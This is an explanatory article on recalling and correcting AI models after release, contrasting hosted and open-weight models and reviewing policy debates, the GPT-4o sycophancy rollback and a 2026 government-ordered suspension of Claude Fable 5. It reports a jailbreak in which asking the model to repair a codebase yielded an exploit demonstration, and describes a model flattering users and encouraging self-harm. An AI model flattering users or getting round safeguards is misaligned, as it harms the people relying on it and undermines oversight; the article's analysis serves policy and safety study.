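# Recalling and correcting AI models after release

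## What it means to recall or correct an AI model

AI companies sometimes discover that a model is faulty only after the public has started using it. A chatbot may flatter its users into bad decisions, or someone may find a way round the safeguards that stop it from helping with crimes. The company can then try to take the model out of use or repair it, much as a carmaker does with a bad brake. But a car is a single object, usually with a registered owner, while an AI model is a file of numbers that may sit on one company's servers, on thousands of computers whose owners that company cannot name, or both. How much of a release a developer can undo depends largely on where the file is. In June 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cut all its customers off from Claude Fable 5 to comply with a US government order, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to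 suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

### Weights and who holds them

Researchers call the numbers in the file "weights". Training adjusts them a little at a time until the model produces good answers. Running the model means putting a question through a very long calculation in which the weights stay fixed. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, or change it by training it further, without needing the developer's permission.

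The weights of a hosted model stay on servers that the provider controls, and users send requests over the internet and get answers back. With an open-weight model, the developer has put the weights online for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot use at all to models released with their training data and code and no restrictions. For correcting a fault, most of these distinctions matter less than whether the weights ever leave the provider's machines. A customer who pays to fine-tune GPT-5, which means training it further on their own examples, gets a variant that OpenAI still runs. Someone who fine-tunes Meta's Llama 4 can keep the result on a laptop or a rented server without Meta knowing about it.

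### From developer to user

Suppose a company trains a model and offers it as a hosted service. A software firm builds a note-taking application on the model, a hospital buys the application, and a doctor dictates notes into it every morning.

The developer has the most power over what the doctor gets. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do with a model it hosts: monitor use, limit the rate of requests, detect odd activity, investigate abuse, revoke a customer's access, update the safeguards and discontinue the model. The developer can also replace the weights with a better set. Any of these measures can take effect without the hospital doing anything.

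Many customers buy access to models from a cloud platform, a firm that rents out computing power, and the platform can shut off that access itself. Anthropic announces the dates on which old models will stop working in *Model deprecations*, but the dates apply only to platforms that Anthropic operates. Partner-operated platforms such as Amazon Bedrock set their own schedules, according to *模型弃用*, the Chinese edition of the same page. A model can therefore be withdrawn from one platform and still be available on another. These schedules are for planned shutdowns, and a platform may well act faster when there is a safety problem, but the developer still depends on the platform to act.

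Only the developer can repair the model for everyone who uses it. The software firm cannot change the weights, but it can add a filter, rewrite the instructions its application sends with each request, or switch to a different model. The hospital can turn the application off for its staff, and the doctor can stop using it.

This picture assumes that the provider controls the servers, but sometimes it does not. Claude is not an open-weight model, yet Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that it has no visibility into its models, and no "kill switch" for them, once the Pentagon has deployed them, as Axios reported in *Anthropic: No "kill switch" for AI in classified settings* (2026). Newsday, covering the same filing, specified that this concerned classified military networks. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the point, since the Pentagon had labelled it a supply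 chain risk and it could not sabotage models it had no way to reach. If the claim is right, though, a closed model can be as far beyond its developer's reach as a downloaded one, although the developer knows whom to contact about it.

### Copies and derivatives

Now suppose the company also publishes the weights on Hugging Face, a website where people share models. The hospital downloads a copy to run on its own machines, so that patient records never leave the building. Another firm trains the model further on medical notes and uploads the result. A hobbyist shrinks that version by rounding its weights, so that it can run on cheaper hardware, and posts it somewhere else. Models made by modifying another model's weights are called derivatives. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes chains with many stages of modification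 and redistribution, often crossing national borders.

No single party now controls every copy. The hospital, the medical firm and the hobbyist can each delete or change only their own. The developer can publish a corrected version and urge people to adopt it, and Hugging Face can remove the faulty one. Bengio and colleagues judge that removal is a real obstacle to casual misusers, but it does not affect copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere. Derivatives are even harder to fix, because the medical firm would have to repeat its own training on the corrected weights, and the hobbyist would then have to shrink the new version again. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) concede in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that updates to open-weight models work only if downstream developers choose to adopt them, which is not guaranteed. The admission is somewhat more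 credible because Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes such models, co-wrote the framework.

A recall or correction can still reach some users of open-weight models. The largest of these models need more computing power than most people own, which is a good reason to rent access from a company that hosts them. That company can patch or drop the model for all its customers at once. But it is usually not the developer, and several of its competitors may be serving the same weights.

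### Withdrawal, recall, correction, rollback and retirement

People use "withdrawal", "recall" and "correction" loosely, but it helps to distinguish them. A withdrawal ends the supply of a model or access to it. A recall aims to take back or disable copies already in use. A correction is any change meant to remove a fault from a model in use, such as adding a filter, releasing a retrained version or returning to an earlier one.

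A rollback is a return to the previous version of a model. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o in 2025 after an April update that, according to Casper and colleagues, made the model excessively sycophantic and prone to encourage self-harm. They compare this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published and which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI had no similar way to undo that release.

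Retirement is a provider's planned shutdown of an old hosted model, and usually nothing has gone wrong. At Anthropic, an "active" model becomes "legacy" when it stops receiving updates, then "deprecated" when it has a shutdown date and a recommended replacement. A deprecated model still works, but once it is "retired", requests to it fail. But Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, partly so that it can bring old models back.

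European law has its own definitions of two of the five words. Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the recall of an AI system is any measure that aims to achieve its return to the provider, or "taking out of service or disabling the use of" a system already made available to deployers. A deployer is a person or body that uses the system for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes, so the definition, read literally, leaves out a system that only hobbyists have. Withdrawal is any measure that aims to prevent a system "in the supply chain being made available on the market". Both definitions depend on the aim of the measure, so one that reaches only one copy in ten can still be a recall.

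A carmaker withdraws a car by stopping deliveries to dealers and recalls it by finding the drivers. The provider of a hosted AI model does both by shutting off access. New customers can't get the model, and existing customers lose it because they never had a copy. That is why Anthropic could describe ending access as "recalling a commercial model."

Tartaro's *Recall and Withdrawal of AI systems* uses "recall" more broadly still. It adapts an international standard for consumer product recalls and counts remote deactivation, patching, rollback and restrictions on access as ways of recalling a cloud-based system, so its idea of recall includes correction. The list of corrective actions in *Article 20* of the EU AI Act is closer to the distinctions drawn here. A provider whose high-risk system breaks the rules must bring it into conformity, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. Article 20 lists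 disabling separately, although Article 3 treats it as a form of recall. The definitions in Article 3 cover AI systems, whereas the power in *Article 93* to request a withdrawal or recall concerns general-purpose models.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, withdrawal and recall again become separate tasks. The developer can withdraw the model in minutes by taking down the download page, but to recall it, the developer would have to find the copies. Tartaro recommends that organisations be able to identify quickly every instance of a system in use, where it runs and who is responsible for it. A host can get much of this information from its own customer records, whereas a developer that has published its weights has only a download count.

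### How much of a fault remains

A simple formula shows how these pieces combine. Call each route by which people use a model a channel, and let E(t) be the remaining exposure at time t after the developer issues a correction, meaning the share of the fault's original occurrences that still continues. Then

E(t) = sum over channels of s × (1 − a(t) × f)

where

- s is the channel's share of all use,
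- a(t) is the part of that use which the correction has reached by time t,
- f is the part of the fault that the correction prevents where it has arrived.

Within a channel, the correction removes a(t) × f of the fault and leaves 1 − a(t) × f. The total, E, is the sum of these remainders, each weighted by its channel's share. At the start, a is zero in every channel, so E is 1. The same formula covers switching a model off, with f equal to 1 wherever the switch works, because a model that is not running cannot produce the fault.

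Here is an example with invented numbers. Hosted use makes up 80% of a model's use, and downloaded copies make up the other 20%. The developer issues a fix that prevents 99% of the fault's occurrences. The fix reaches all hosted use at once and 30% of downloaded use after some months.

| Channel | s | a | f | s × (1 − a × f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.99 | 0.008 |
| Downloaded | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.99 | 0.141 |
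| Total | 1.00 | | | 0.149 |

About 15% of the fault remains, and roughly 95% of that is in downloaded copies, although they account for only a fifth of use. A perfect fix, with f equal to 1 in both channels, would only reduce the total to 14%. Getting the existing fix to 60% of downloaded use instead of 30% would reduce it to about 9%.

The formula is crude because it counts every occurrence as equally bad and assumes that people stay in the channel they were in. It is mainly useful for locating disagreements, because disputes about recalling AI models are about s, a and f.

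For s, share of use is a fair substitute for share of the fault only if the fault occurs equally often everywhere. That seems plausible for flattery but much less so for deliberate misuse, since a person planning a crime has good reason to prefer a copy that nobody monitors. If downloaded copies accounted for 60% of the original occurrences, the same fix would leave about 43% of the fault in place. The true share is hard to establish because, as Casper and colleagues note, researchers struggle to track how open-weight models spread and what people do with them.

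The value of *a* seems most certain for hosted models, where the example sets it to 1. Partner platforms that update on their own timetables could keep it below 1 for a while, and a classified network could do so for longer. For downloaded copies, *a* starts low and may stop rising well short of 1, since nobody can compel the holders to update. Download figures are little help in estimating it, because they measure how many times people fetched a file, not how many copies are still running or how many of those have the fix.

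The example's value of 99% for f is generous. If the filter on the hosted model stops only half of the fault and the downloaded channel is unchanged, remaining exposure rises to 54%. About three quarters of that is on the provider's own servers, even though the correction reached every user there on the first day.

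## Three views of how reversible a release is

People who argue over whether to release an AI model disagree about how much harm a developer can still prevent once the model is out. Some also think a company or government that can recall models is more dangerous than most faulty models. Their positions fall roughly into three groups. The first is that developers should release models, watch how people use them and correct what goes wrong. The second is that release is largely irreversible, so precautions have to come before it. The third is that people need copies nobody can take away from them. A person can hold more than one of these views. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, for example, have argued for parts of the first and third.

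### Release, observe and correct

In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it once imagined artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any mental task as well as a person, arriving in a single jump. Developers could then practice for it only by treating today's weaker systems with exaggerated caution, which is why OpenAI at first held back its GPT-2 model. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It calls this approach "iterative deployment".

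The argument has three premises:

1. Real use reveals faults that tests miss.
2. Models improve gradually and take a long time to reach important uses, so the early faults are small.
3. Once a developer finds a fault, it can quickly change the model or restrict access to it.

If all three are true, a developer that releases early and corrects its mistakes will end up with safer models than one that waits and tries to guess what will go wrong.

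There is good evidence that tests miss faults. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool for predicting sepsis sold by Epic, a medical-records company. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which a hospital does not yet know when it needs the prediction. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that works on its own for long periods and that, in use, failed in ways the existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. The method worked as intended here, but conditions were very favourable because the model was in limited use inside the company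 that made it.

The case for slow spread is more mixed. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition lets people and institutions adapt while the stakes are fairly low. Narayanan and Kapoor note that electricity took decades to raise productivity because factory owners first had to redesign their factories around it. They cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They expect even slower adoption where mistakes are serious, because organisations want a system to perform well on minor tasks before they trust it with major ones. But their figures are over two years old, and Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems by early 2026. A chatbot that flatters people can also harm them even if no employer has reorganised its work around AI.

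The premise that models can be changed quickly is strongest for hosted models, because the provider, unlike a carmaker, does not have to call anything in for repair. OpenAI gave this as a reason for selling access to GPT-3 in 2020 instead of publishing the model, and warned that access to an open model "cannot be adjusted" if harmful uses emerge. OpenAI's argument for releasing models and correcting them later therefore began as an argument against publishing weights. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI also acknowledges that some future models may be too risky for general release, and suggests limiting them to trusted users.

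Narayanan and Kapoor's approach depends much less on being able to change the model. A model asked for a persuasive email has no way to detect whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so they would put the main defences in spam filters, browsers and staff training. They include the publication of a powerful model's weights among the shocks society should prepare to absorb.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected to where the company's 2025 statement puts the burden of proof. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the statement subtly favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. This seems a fair worry, because if tests miss important faults, a developer will rarely have such evidence before release, and a rule that requires it to stop a release will allow nearly every release.

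### Release as a one-way step

In *Beyond the Binary* (2025), Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". They are concerned that a developer decides once whether to release the weights, before seeing how the public will use the model, and cannot reverse that decision. They do not claim that every open release is harmful.

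On this view, real use reveals hidden faults, which is a reason not to publish weights too soon. Casper and colleagues recommend research on staged deployment, in which a developer offers partial access first and watches for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of openness, with stricter conditions for more capable models. Both proposals keep OpenAI's method of learning from use but apply it before the weights are public.

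Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they warn that people may discover that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has misused it. They would therefore ask developers to demonstrate safety before release. This relies on tests, which Bengio and colleagues report have become less reliable as models get better at distinguishing tests from real use. A model might pass the tests and still be dangerous, or its developer might never be able to show enough to satisfy a cautious regulator.

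Many developers and policymakers instead look at marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to the danger from models and other tools that people already have. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, a later article by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, gives OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss as an example. OpenAI delayed its release in July 2025 for more testing. It trained the model to do malicious tasks, concluded that the resulting version was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and released gpt-oss. The article objects that this standard shifts as the models available for comparison change.

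Small increases in risk can add up when developers cannot withdraw open-weight models. Suppose, for illustration, that each new model raises the risk by 5% compared with what was already available, and that regulators accept an increase of that size. After ten releases, the risk would be about 1.63 times its starting level (1.05^10), even though every release passed. Withdrawing old models could bring the baseline back down, but since developers cannot do this, each release makes the next one look more acceptable.

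Hosted models could also have this problem if thieves stole their weights. Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they warn that current security may not stop the most sophisticated attackers.

Another argument for irreversibility rests on society's dependence on AI rather than on the spread of copies. *What failure looks like* (Paul Christiano, 2019) describes a society that hands more and more decisions to AI systems trained to hit measurable targets. A police force might use AI to reduce reported crime, for example, and end up suppressing complaints instead of preventing crime. For a while, people notice such problems and patch them. As the systems become more complicated, people need AI to do the patching too, and a country that slows down falls behind its rivals economically and militarily. Eventually, society could not recover if many automated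 systems failed together. The developer might still hold every copy and have a working off switch, but using it would do so much damage that nobody would dare.

Reliance on AI systems could also weaken people politically. Governments and employers listen to people partly because they need people's work. If AI systems did most of that work, people who wanted to switch the systems off would have less leverage.

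Christiano adds that developers who are good at catching small failures may find it harder to learn from mistakes, because there may be no medium-sized failures to warn everybody before a disaster. Successful corrections would then give people false confidence.

Carl Shulman, replying to the post, doubted that a society would stay in this half-controlled state for long. He thought people with reasonably trustworthy AI would use it to reverse the damage, while people who had lost the power to reverse it would soon lose control almost entirely. Christiano said his median expectation was that people would avoid catastrophe. His essay is best read as an account of how things could go wrong, and he does not say how much dependence is too much.

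### Recall as a danger in itself

Many defenders of open weights agree that nobody can call the copies back, and regard that as a protection. A provider that can cut off a criminal can also cut off a hospital, a newspaper or a foreign university. It might do so for commercial reasons or because a government orders it to, and the user of a hosted model cannot refuse, unlike someone who has the weights and a computer to run them on.

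The June 2026 order that cut off every Claude Fable 5 customer fits this worry. The order worked as it should if the model was dangerous, but a business in another country could reasonably conclude that the US government can cut it off from its supplier.

Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source website software Drupal, defends open weights in *Responsibility follows control* (July 2026). He wrote it after press reports that the US government had looked at ways to limit American firms' use of open-weight models from China, and after more than 230 companies and organisations had signed a letter defending open weights. Buytaert thinks organisations should control their own infrastructure and data rather than depend on a few providers, and that the law should place duties on whoever controls each decision. Developers would be responsible for testing and release, product makers for what their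 products can do, and users for deliberate misuse.

Researchers have their own reasons for wanting permanent copies. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the best available. A researcher with a saved copy can also repeat an experiment years later, even if the provider has changed or retired the hosted version.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a state that seriously wanted to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would have to restrict open-weight models, and then hosted access to capable models. They add that the next powerful technology would bring the same demands, so a measure against one risk could turn into a permanent expansion of state power. They compare this with American controls on encryption. The government restricted exports of encryption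 software, proposed back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer, but courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and online banking came to depend on encryption. The comparison is useful but limited, because encryption mostly protects the people who use it, which may not be true of a model that can help someone make a biological weapon.

Buytaert calls irreversibility the strongest argument against his position. If a model made catastrophic harm much easier, he writes, its release could be the last moment at which anyone had meaningful control. He would therefore let a government block a release, but only with clear evidence on two points:

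- The release would make catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties, much easier than it already is with closed models and other available tools.
- Blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger, and not just move the model to another country or another website.

As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, though he thought one eventually would. The second may be even harder to meet. If developers in several countries are about to publish similar models, no single government can show that blocking one of them would help much, however dangerous the models are. The test sensibly guards against pointless restrictions, but it could also lead every country to wait for the others to act first.

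His experience with Drupal has a similar limit. When someone privately reports a security flaw, Drupal's security team prepares a fix, publishes a warning and tells website owners to upgrade. Most owners have a reason to install the fix because they want a secure website, but someone who downloaded a model to remove its safeguards does not want them back.

### What slow progress buys

Many people who are relaxed about AI risk argue that progress will be slow enough for society to notice mistakes and fix them. This has a hidden premise, which is that a correction can reach the models in use before the harm is done. For a single fault, the condition is

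D + F + R < H

where

- D is the time it takes to detect the fault,
- F is the time it takes to develop a fix,
- R is the time the fix takes to reach the copies that matter,
- H is the time from release until the fault does serious harm.

Slow progress can lengthen H, the time before a model does serious damage, because weaker models may take longer to do it. It can also make problems easier to detect, because developers have longer to study each model before the next one arrives. But it does little to shorten R, the time needed to fix a model. R may be only hours for a hosted model, but it is infinite for a downloaded copy whose owner refuses the fix, so no amount of extra time is enough to correct that copy.

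Some faults do a little harm every month instead of causing one disaster, and extra time can make these worse. Suppose a fault causes 100 incidents a month, and remaining exposure levels off at 15% after the fix. That leaves 15 incidents a month, or 180 a year, for as long as people keep using the uncorrected copies. Rapid progress might end this sooner by giving those users a reason to switch to a better model.

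When Narayanan and Kapoor call the spread of AI slow, they mean that people and organisations take time to change how they work, not that models take long to become available. Slow adoption helps with accidents at work, because fewer organisations are relying on a faulty model when someone discovers the fault. It helps much less with deliberate misuse, because a criminal can use a model the same day they download it. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this in their 2026 essay, writing that an attacker does not need to go through the slow process of organisational adoption.

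Technologies that are adopted slowly may also be slow to withdraw. A factory owner who had spent years redesigning a building around electric motors could not easily go back to steam, and a hospital that has rebuilt its record-keeping around a model could have similar trouble giving it up.

If OpenAI is right, slow progress gives developers time to fix mistakes, as long as most use stays on servers where they can apply the fixes. Özcan and her colleagues would want to use that time before publication to test models and prepare society, because much less can be done afterwards. Christiano's argument is more worrying, because people could become unable to do without the systems during a long and comfortable transition.

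Kapoor and Narayanan offer a way around the hidden premise. Even if nobody can correct every copy of a model that finds software flaws, people can still fix the software. If a model might help someone order dangerous DNA, the companies that make DNA can screen their orders. R then becomes the time it takes for these protections to reach the likely targets. That could also be long, since Kapoor and Narayanan accept that many schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended and that the American government has a weak record on this sort of work. They also think that restricting models gains a few months at most. But those months could be valuable if defenders used them well, and Kapoor and Narayanan agree that restrictions might help in the short run.

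### Competition between developers

So far this has assumed one developer with one faulty model. With several developers, a correction may fix the model without removing the danger.

If a company withdraws a hosted model because it is too good at helping people break into computers, attackers can switch to a rival's model with the same ability. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for safety tests and published it a month later. Özcan and colleagues report that within weeks of its publication, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without comparable evaluations. Bengio and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. When a company withdraws a dangerous capability, it may therefore be only months before anyone can download a model with a similar one.

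This matters less when only one model has the fault. The excessive flattery in GPT-4o came from a particular update, so OpenAI could remove it by rolling that update back, whatever its competitors were doing. But many developers want their models to be good at finding security flaws, and no single company can recall that skill.

Competition also affects every part of the inequality. Developers in a hurry have less time to find faults before release, and they may hesitate to pause a model if their customers would leave. More capable models arrive sooner, which can shorten the time before serious harm. The argument from slow progress therefore works only if other companies also move slowly, or can at least correct their own models in time.

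Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried, because races to cut corners on safety are an old problem. Regulators eased such races among meatpackers, steamboat operators and mining companies by making them bear the costs of their accidents. In self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did better than its more aggressive rivals. Cruise lost its licence and was heading for closure, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

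This is encouraging, but the authorities could take Cruise's cars off the road, and the threat of losing a licence restrains a company only if withdrawing its product works. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that social media went less well, partly because it is hard to trace a specific harm to one product. Harm from a modified copy of an open-weight model may be at least as hard to trace.

They also see little reason for countries to relax safety to compete with each other, since a country that lets companies deploy AI carelessly will suffer most of the accidents itself. They exclude military AI from this argument and treat deliberate misuse separately. Published weights complicate the argument, because a model released in one country can do harm in any other, and the country that allowed the release may suffer little of that harm.

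Still, competition makes some withdrawals easier. A hospital that can choose among five suppliers can manage without one of them, and no single company or government can cut it off. Advocates of open weights value competition for this reason, but having alternatives also makes it harder to cut off criminals.

### Questions that divide the views

Much of this dispute comes down to four questions that evidence could help to answer.

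- Who holds the copies? If nearly all harmful use takes place on servers that developers control, releasing and correcting could work well. If it takes place mainly on downloaded copies, most of the caution has to come before publication.
- Who depends on the model? A provider can withdraw a model that people use for amusement at little cost, but withdrawing one that runs a hospital's records could do more harm than the fault. The more people depend on a hosted model, the stronger the case for having copies that no provider can switch off, and the stronger Christiano's warning.
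- Who resists withdrawal, and can they stop it? Resistance can protect users from an arbitrary decision, but it can also keep a dangerous model running.
- Do the fixes work? If a correction leaves most of a fault in place, control over every copy will not help much unless the developer is also willing to switch the model off.

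## Switching off or patching a hosted model

The provider of a hosted model has many options short of turning it off. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) gave an early account of them in *Deployment corrections*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They borrowed much of it from the way cybersecurity teams respond to break-ins. Their advice applies only where the developer, or a company between the developer and the user, still controls access to the model. They considered the same restrictions largely unenforceable for open-source models.

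### The range of measures

O'Brien and colleagues describe five kinds of correction, which a developer can combine:

- Restricting users: the developer blocks particular people or groups, or keeps the model only for an approved list.
- Restricting frequency: it caps the number of requests, users or applications.
- Restricting capabilities: it filters the answers, stops customers from fine-tuning the model, or retrains the model to steer it away from dangerous tasks.
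- Restricting uses: it bans high-stakes applications, or stops the model from browsing the web and operating other software.
- Shutdown: it takes the model off the market, cuts power to the machines, deletes the model, or keeps it offline until independent reviewers approve its return.

A developer might let outside auditors keep fine-tuning a model while removing fine-tuning access for everyone else. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company raises the number of requests customers can make per hour, and people use the extra requests to run AI agents that try to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit but exempts customers such as emergency services and energy companies, so nobody loses access to the model entirely.

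The paper separates containing an incident from repairing its cause. If someone uses a model to design a dangerous pathogen, the developer can contain the incident by closing that person's account. To repair the cause, the developer has to change the model so that the next person who tries will fail. This may take much longer because the developer also has to check that the repair hasn't created new faults. Neither step retrieves a design the first person has already sent to others.

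Some faults spread too quickly to wait for a committee to decide. In another scenario, a model begins giving strange answers at one in the morning, and by five the security team suspects a hack. The team's leader shuts the model down without waking the chief executive. O'Brien and colleagues want companies to decide in advance who may shut a model down, and mention Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line.

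### Why companies hesitate

A company that shuts down a model may break its customers' software, lose customers to rivals, damage its reputation or breach its contracts. O'Brien and colleagues propose that developers write the right to restrict a model into their contracts, and make exceptions to any guarantee of uninterrupted service, so that they aren't under pressure to bring back a dangerous model early. Customers in sensitive fields would need a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff.

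Contracts do little about competition. A careless rival may pick up the customers, and open-source models may soon reach the same level anyway.

The paper predicts that companies will become more hesitant to withdraw models as people come to depend on them. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic posts, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because it made things up, but few people had built anything on either. Companies might be less willing to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses use.

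In 2023, switching off or patching a hosted model was mostly a proposal, illustrated with made-up cases and a few short precedents. Developers have since done much of what was proposed to some of the world's most widely used models. They have restored an old version, filtered requests, substituted a weaker model, limited access to approved organisations and suspended a model for everyone. The paper was right about the tools and about the reluctance to use them. It mostly describes a developer deciding to correct its own model, but in the largest case so far a government made the decision.

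### The GPT-4o rollback

The easiest correction is to restore the previous version. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, after an update led the model to flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI published its account a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Over the weekend it watched early use and read users' complaints, and by Sunday it had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it started moving everyone back to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new problems. The fault lasted about five days from the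 first release to the end of the rollback, though the worst was probably over after three or four.

The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Users' approval is much less reassuring when the fault is flattery, since people often enjoy being flattered. Some expert testers said before release that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-launch test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the good results, and later called this the wrong decision.

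In its early explanation, OpenAI attributed the flattery to several changes that each looked useful alone but combined badly. One change added a reward signal, a score that training uses to favour some answers over others, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This, it said, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. OpenAI said it would in future let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when no test could measure them precisely.

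Conditions for the rollback were close to ideal because OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself, the earlier version was ready to use, and few people had had time to depend on the new one. By contrast, many users protested when OpenAI later removed GPT-4o altogether. The rollback did not help people who had already acted on bad advice.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for cybersecurity defenders, could use it.

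On Friday 12 June, at 5:21pm Eastern Time, the US government used its export-control powers to order Anthropic to bar every foreign national from Fable and Mythos, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported the shutdown in Fortune at 12:25 the next morning, so Anthropic suspended the models within about seven hours of receiving the order.

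In the paper's terms, the government had ordered a restriction on users, one of the milder measures. It became a shutdown because Anthropic could not tell users apart by nationality. O'Brien and colleagues had noted that some restrictions would require companies to know who their customers are, and that people who reach a model through another company's application are especially hard to identify. A provider that had verified everyone's nationality could have kept the models running for Americans, but it would have had to collect identity documents from a very large number of people, many of whom might reasonably have preferred a short suspension.

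#### What the jailbreak showed

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. A jailbreak is a way of getting round a model's safeguards, usually by phrasing a request in an odd way. On the day of the order, Anthropic understood that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws in it. Fable 5 identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

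Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work and none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion, but outsiders with access to the report could check much of it because the other models were publicly available. If the comparison is right, suspending Fable 5 barely hindered an attacker who wanted to do what the report described. The comparison doesn't show how much more a determined attacker could have done with Fable 5 using a better technique.

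Part of the disagreement comes from how Anthropic's safety classifiers work. These smaller AI systems check requests and answers, and Anthropic deliberately sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless, which creates a safety margin around the dangerous tasks. Anthropic considers jailbreaks that reach only into this margin the mildest kind. More serious ones unlock a specific harmful task, and the worst, called "universal" jailbreaks, unlock a whole class of harmful tasks. Anthropic placed the Amazon technique in the mildest group. A government official who learns only that somebody got past the safeguards cannot tell which kind of jailbreak it was.

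#### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objection

The government said it was protecting national security. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government feared hostile actors could bypass the safeguards and use the models maliciously. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and officials had presented their evidence only verbally.

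Anthropic objected that a narrow potential jailbreak should not be grounds for "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Before release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic doubted that any company could make a model perfectly resistant, so it believed that withdrawing every model with a narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but said they should do so through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

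This is a good argument against the rule, but the government may have had a different rule in mind. Anthropic had predicted that someone would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually, and it described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had the same abilities behind its safeguards. An official with incomplete information could sensibly prefer a pause of a few weeks, which the government can end, to a wave of attacks that nobody can undo. But the government never published an account of its evidence that would let anyone judge whether the risk was serious enough to justify a pause.

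Outside reactions to the order were divided. Dean Ball, a former adviser in the Trump administration, wrote on X that he could not tell whether it was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security, but he called it "cartoonish" either way. He noted that the same administration favoured exporting advanced AI chips to China. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its models were. Kahn, who reports both views, adds that people were suspicious because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March after a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

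Before the order, the government had asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted, according to a Politico report cited by Bove. This fits the prediction that companies hesitate to withdraw their models, although Amodei may also have sincerely thought the jailbreak trivial. Both motives were probably present, since the model was at most three days old, Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public earlier that month, and its technical case was fairly strong.

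#### The repair and the return

While the models were off, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier to block the Amazon technique. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8.

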